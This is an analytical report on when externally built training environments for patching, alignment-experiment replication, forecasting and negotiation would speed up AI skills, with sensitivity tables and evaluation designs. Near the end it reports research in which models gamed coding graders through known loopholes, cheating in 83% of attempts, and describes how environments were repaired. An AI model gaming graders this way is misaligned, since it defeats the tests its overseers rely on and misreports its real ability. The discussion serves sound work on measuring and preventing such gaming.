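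The evidence on g comes from smaller models. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on recent vulnerabilities from 5.3% to 35.8% by training it to imitate successful repairs. *CyberForge* (2026) reports gains of 3.3 to 14.7 points on SEC-bench, a patching benchmark. Some of that gain may be skill at suppressing crashes, because SEC-bench checks only whether the original crash has stopped. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol already passes 97.3% of SEC-bench. A frontier model starts much higher than these small models, so 4 points seems reasonable for g.

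Two months is probably too long for s. Luo and colleagues' agents needed 48 minutes on average to recreate a vulnerability, a job that takes experts 5 to 24 hours, and the team released more than 1,000 training environments for anyone to use. Developers are also working on security themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training models to write inputs that trigger known bugs, using a public collection with tens of thousands of confirmed cases. This trains attack skills, but SEC-bench's patching tasks come partly from the same collection, so a developer could also use it to train models to repair bugs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme that helps open-source maintainers deal with critical flaws, including one in PHP that a security firm found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The programme and Anthropic's job adverts show strong interest, though the programme isn't evidence of training on patching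 tasks. I therefore find a 60% chance of uptake believable.

An r of 3 is a guess based on how quickly coding skills have improved. It may count some security environments twice, since Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argued that the trend already includes developers' improvements to their environments. But the gain would still be zero if r were 2.

The project could make the skill arrive sooner if its graders were better than the substitute's. If weak grading meant the substitute added only 2 points, the skill would arrive in month 2.7 without the project, so the project's expected gain would be 0.4 months. A funder who still wants to support patching should therefore pay for tests like the maintainers' rather than more bugs.

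### Reproducing alignment experiments

In this project, a model would read an alignment paper with the results removed and try to reproduce them. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) did this for machine learning in general, removing individual figures from 100 papers to make 242 training tasks and 68 test tasks. The agent has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce each figure, often with a smaller version of the experiment. A judging model scores each attempt using a guide written for that task, and 20 experts ranked attempts to check whether the judge agreed with them.

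The trained agent, which has 27 billion parameters and gives its coding work to GPT-5.5, scored on average 6% better than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% better than GPT-5.5 working alone. This is encouraging but doesn't measure g, which is the difference between the same frontier model with and without the tasks. The judge was also a version of GPT-5.5, though the experts agreed that the trained agent was stronger on attempts where the judge preferred it.

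The same work is a reason to worry about s. AI systems generated the tasks and people only inspected them, so a developer could probably run a similar pipeline on alignment papers within weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists other task sets that a developer could adapt, such as EXP-Bench, with experiments from 51 AI papers, and RExBench, with 12 extensions of published work. Five months is plausible only if developers don't get round to making these tasks or find the grading harder than it looks.

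There is no standard public test of reproducing alignment experiments, so there is little evidence for the values of x and r. The shortfall may be close to zero for experiments with a fixed score, like those in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The paper warns that automated researchers' errors could go unnoticed where people have to judge the results, so the 12 points should refer to experiments of that kind. The 30% chance of uptake is based on developers' interest in automating safety research, but it is lower than that interest alone would suggest because their own staff are experts in it.

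### Forecasting or negotiation advice

For forecasting, 12 months looks much too long an estimate of the wait for a substitute. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) was already about scaling up training data for forecasting with RL, and *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training on 52,183 questions generated from news articles. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment built from more than 2,100 settled questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, in which the model could search only for information published before each question's cut-off date. The small model trained there practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, with an error score of 0.254 against 0.256. Opus 4.5 is no longer close to the frontier, but the method for building such an environment is now public. With a substitute due in six months or less, the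 project's gain is zero.

Negotiation is a better candidate, because it has few obvious paying users and no natural supply of graded examples. A builder could simulate two parties with private preferences and have a program compare their agreement with the best one available to both. Whether practice with invented preferences would help real diplomats is unknown, so the estimates of 4 points and an r of 1 are little more than placeholders. For safety, the grader should reward agreements that are good for both sides rather than how much one side wins. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group gain power over everyone else, and that tools for making commitments could help people extort others.

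Forecasting and negotiation need separate estimates. The 0.6 months in the table applies, at best, to negotiation.

### Changing one input at a time

This table gives the expected months gained when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same. Uptake for patching can't exceed 1, so it rises to 1 instead of doubling.

| Input changed | Patching: half / twice | Alignment: half / twice | Forecasting or negotiation: half / twice |
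|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 | 0.6 / 0 |
| r | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.45 | 0 / 0.3 |
| g | 0 / 0.8 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 1.2 |
| s | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.6 |
| u | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 1.2 |

For patching, uptake makes no difference, so the funder shouldn't spend time persuading developers until it has checked s. Even if the substitute were four months away, the expected gain would be only 0.8 months.

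For the alignment project, varying g produces the widest range of results, from 0.15 to 1.5 months. But getting s wrong is riskier, because a substitute that arrived two months earlier than assumed would remove the whole gain. The funder should settle when a substitute would arrive before paying to measure g carefully.

For negotiation, a later substitute adds nothing, because the skill arrives in month 10 anyway. It is more useful to work on uptake, because doubling it doubles the expected gain, and a conversation with a developer might be enough to double it.

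Slower progress reduces the gain to zero in all three projects, even though each point from the environment is then worth more months of progress. If r for negotiation is half a point a month, the model needs 12 months to make up the 6 points that the environment doesn't supply, and the substitute is ready by then.

### Two projects with the same average

The alignment and negotiation projects both have an expected gain of 0.6 months, but they would change the order of skills in different circumstances.

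Suppose a risk-raising skill is due in month 4 and the alignment skill would arrive in month 5 without the project. There is a 30% chance of uptake, which would bring the alignment skill forward to month 3 and reverse the order. Subtracting the average gain of 0.6 months from month 5 gives month 4.4, which is still after the risk-raising skill, so an estimate based only on the average would wrongly treat the project as too small to matter.

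If the risk-raising skill is instead due three months before the targeted one, the alignment project can't reverse the order, because it never gains more than two months. The negotiation project gains four months when a developer uses it, so it has a 15% chance of reversing the order.

The average is a fair guide if nobody has any idea when the risk-raising skill will arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months, each project has a 0.6 in 24 (2.5%) chance of reversing the order.

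The 30% also depends on the substitute arriving in month 5. If it arrives before month 4, the two skills would come in the right order without the project. A 50% chance of that would reduce the project's chance of making the difference to 15%.

### Checking whether a project made a difference

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an outside-built environment made a frontier developer's model acquire a skill earlier. The closest attempt is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which found that models looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that leading developers report than on benchmarks they don't. The paper equates this to two months of progress, though its main estimate of 0.55 units a year implies about 2.6 months. The difference was not statistically significant, and its cause is unclear because developers may choose to report the benchmarks on which they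 do well.

*LeakScale* (2026), which covers the related problem of models training on test material, explains why such analyses seldom succeed. Outsiders often can't see what material a model trained on, and that material may differ from the rest in difficulty or popularity. A funder has an advantage because it can plan the check before handing over the tasks.

#### A private test

The funder should write a test that no developer sees. Before the project starts, it should also fix the instructions, tools, time limit and the level of performance that counts as useful. Details like these can easily affect the results more than training does. In the Northwestern experiments that Pogorelec describes, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 points.

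It should also write down what result would count as success. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) sets a good example. It specified a 15-point drop in advance, found a drop of 14.9, and reported that the result had missed the threshold.

Keeping a test private isn't enough to make it valid, because a model can still score better through familiarity with the type of question. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), specially trained versions of a small mathematics model beat the original by 27 points on average, but the gap almost vanished once all the models had practised on the test's kind of task. The funder can reduce this problem by giving both models the same short practice first, or by using a format that appears nowhere in the training tasks.

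#### Release at different times

If several developers want the environment, the funder can draw lots to decide who gets it first. With four developers, there are six ways to choose the first two, so even if the environment had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that those two would both improve more than the other two. With three developers in each group, the chance falls to one in 20. There are only a few frontier developers, so this method will rarely be conclusive alone.

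Timing is also difficult. In the alignment example, the environment's advantage lasts only until the substitute arrives in month 5. If no developer releases a model before then, outsiders can measure the advantage only if a developer lets them test an unreleased one. Making a developer wait also delays the skill, which is hard to justify if that developer's models were likely to acquire it first.

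#### Comparison with a similar skill

A rising score on a skill is weak evidence that an outside-built environment caused the gain, because AI models are improving at most things. In *One Capability or Many?*, a single common factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and models' scores on that factor closely track their release dates. Comparing the targeted skill with one that the environment doesn't train helps to separate the environment's effect from this general progress.

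Suppose one developer trains on the alignment tasks and another doesn't. The comparison skill is reproducing analyses in computational biology. Four months later the results look like this:

| Developer and skill | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tasks: alignment experiments | 38 | 50 | 12 |
| With the tasks: biology analyses | 41 | 48 | 7 |
| Without the tasks: alignment experiments | 36 | 45 | 9 |
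| Without the tasks: biology analyses | 40 | 47 | 7 |

At the developer with the tasks, alignment rose by 5 points more than biology. At the other developer, alignment rose by 2 points more, perhaps because of something that helped everyone, such as a new public collection of papers. The estimated effect is 5 − 2 = 3 points, or 1.5 months of progress at 2 points a month. This is half the g the funder had assumed.

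This estimate could still be due to chance. With 400 test tasks and one attempt at each, every score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Combining eight independent scores raises the standard error to about 7 points, more than twice the 3-point effect. Ten attempts at each task would reduce it to 2.2 points or less for those particular tasks, which is still too large to be confident about an effect that size.

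Several other things could distort the result:

- The developer that accepted the tasks may already have cared more about alignment research and done other work on it in the same four months. Drawing lots helps with this.
- Practice on alignment experiments may also improve biology analyses, which would hide part of the effect. A less similar comparison skill would avoid the spillover, but its ordinary rate of progress might differ more.
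- If the other developer built its own version, the comparison subtracts that version's effect. That is correct only if the first developer would have built one too.
- The other developer may have trained on answers from the first developer's model, and so received some of the benefit.

The funder can also miss an effect by waiting too long to test for it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models on one coding benchmark and one science benchmark. Three times, an Anthropic model scored unusually high on coding relative to science, and each time the difference had disappeared by the next release. Some of this may be noise, since the comparison used only two benchmarks and an unusually high score is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Even so, the funder should test the first model released after the training, as well as later ones.

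#### An ablation by the developer

An ablation would let the developer measure g much more accurately than anyone outside could. The developer could also keep a random half of the tasks out of training. If the model improves on that half too, it has learned something more general and not just memorised answers.

An ablation does not measure s, however. It might show a gain of 6 points from tasks that the developer would otherwise have bought from a supplier the following week. The funder should therefore ask the developer, before delivery, to write down what it plans to build or buy for the skill in the next year. A confidential statement that the funder can open afterwards would be enough. Plans change, but a written plan is better evidence than what people remember after the project has succeeded.

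### When to stop or change a project

**A substitute appears.** The alignment project loses its whole gain if a developer will train on an equivalent by month 3, and the negotiation project loses its whole gain if a developer will do so by month 6. The funder should then stop buying tasks, however much it has already spent. If the substitute has an obvious weakness, the funder might still use the remaining money to fix it. For example, if someone releases thousands of alignment experiments with an unreliable judging model, the funder could pay experts to improve the judge.

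**When models game the graders,** it is usually worth trying to repair the environment before giving up on it. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, trained a small model on 256 coding tasks with known loopholes. They had first shown it thousands of examples of cheating, so an ordinary model would probably cheat less. Without repairs, the model cheated in 83% of its attempts at new tasks, and its rate of real success on the first try rose only from 9.1% to 9.5%. When an AI agent repaired the environments during training, real success rose to 19.7% and the cheating disappeared. Ignoring the attempts in which the model cheated worked almost as well, with 18.0% real success. Removing every task on which the model had cheated did not work, because it left only five of the 256.

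Builders also have to test the repairs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote to close loopholes rejected the correct solution. If people read 100 randomly chosen high-scoring attempts after the repairs and find no cheating, the true rate of cheating among such attempts is probably below 3%. If cheating is still common after two or three rounds of repairs, the skill may not have a workable grader yet, and the funder should stop ordering tasks for it.

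If no developer confirms using a project's tasks, that is weak evidence at first that none did, since Barber and Denain found that even paid suppliers often don't know how customers use their environments. It becomes stronger evidence if the funder has asked for a simple yes or no. Suppose the alignment project has a 30% chance of uptake, and a developer that used the tasks would confirm it within six months 70% of the time. After six months without a confirmation, the chance of uptake falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.70), or about 11%, and the expected gain falls from 0.6 months to about 0.2.

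The funder can find out whether a developer will use the tasks before spending most of the money. Suppose it spends $500,000 on a pilot and pays the other $4.5 million only if a developer commits to training on the full set. If the pilot reliably identifies the 30% of cases in which a developer would use the tasks, the average cost is $1.85 million instead of $5 million, for the same expected gain. The pilot has to be quick, though, for training on the full set to start by month 3.
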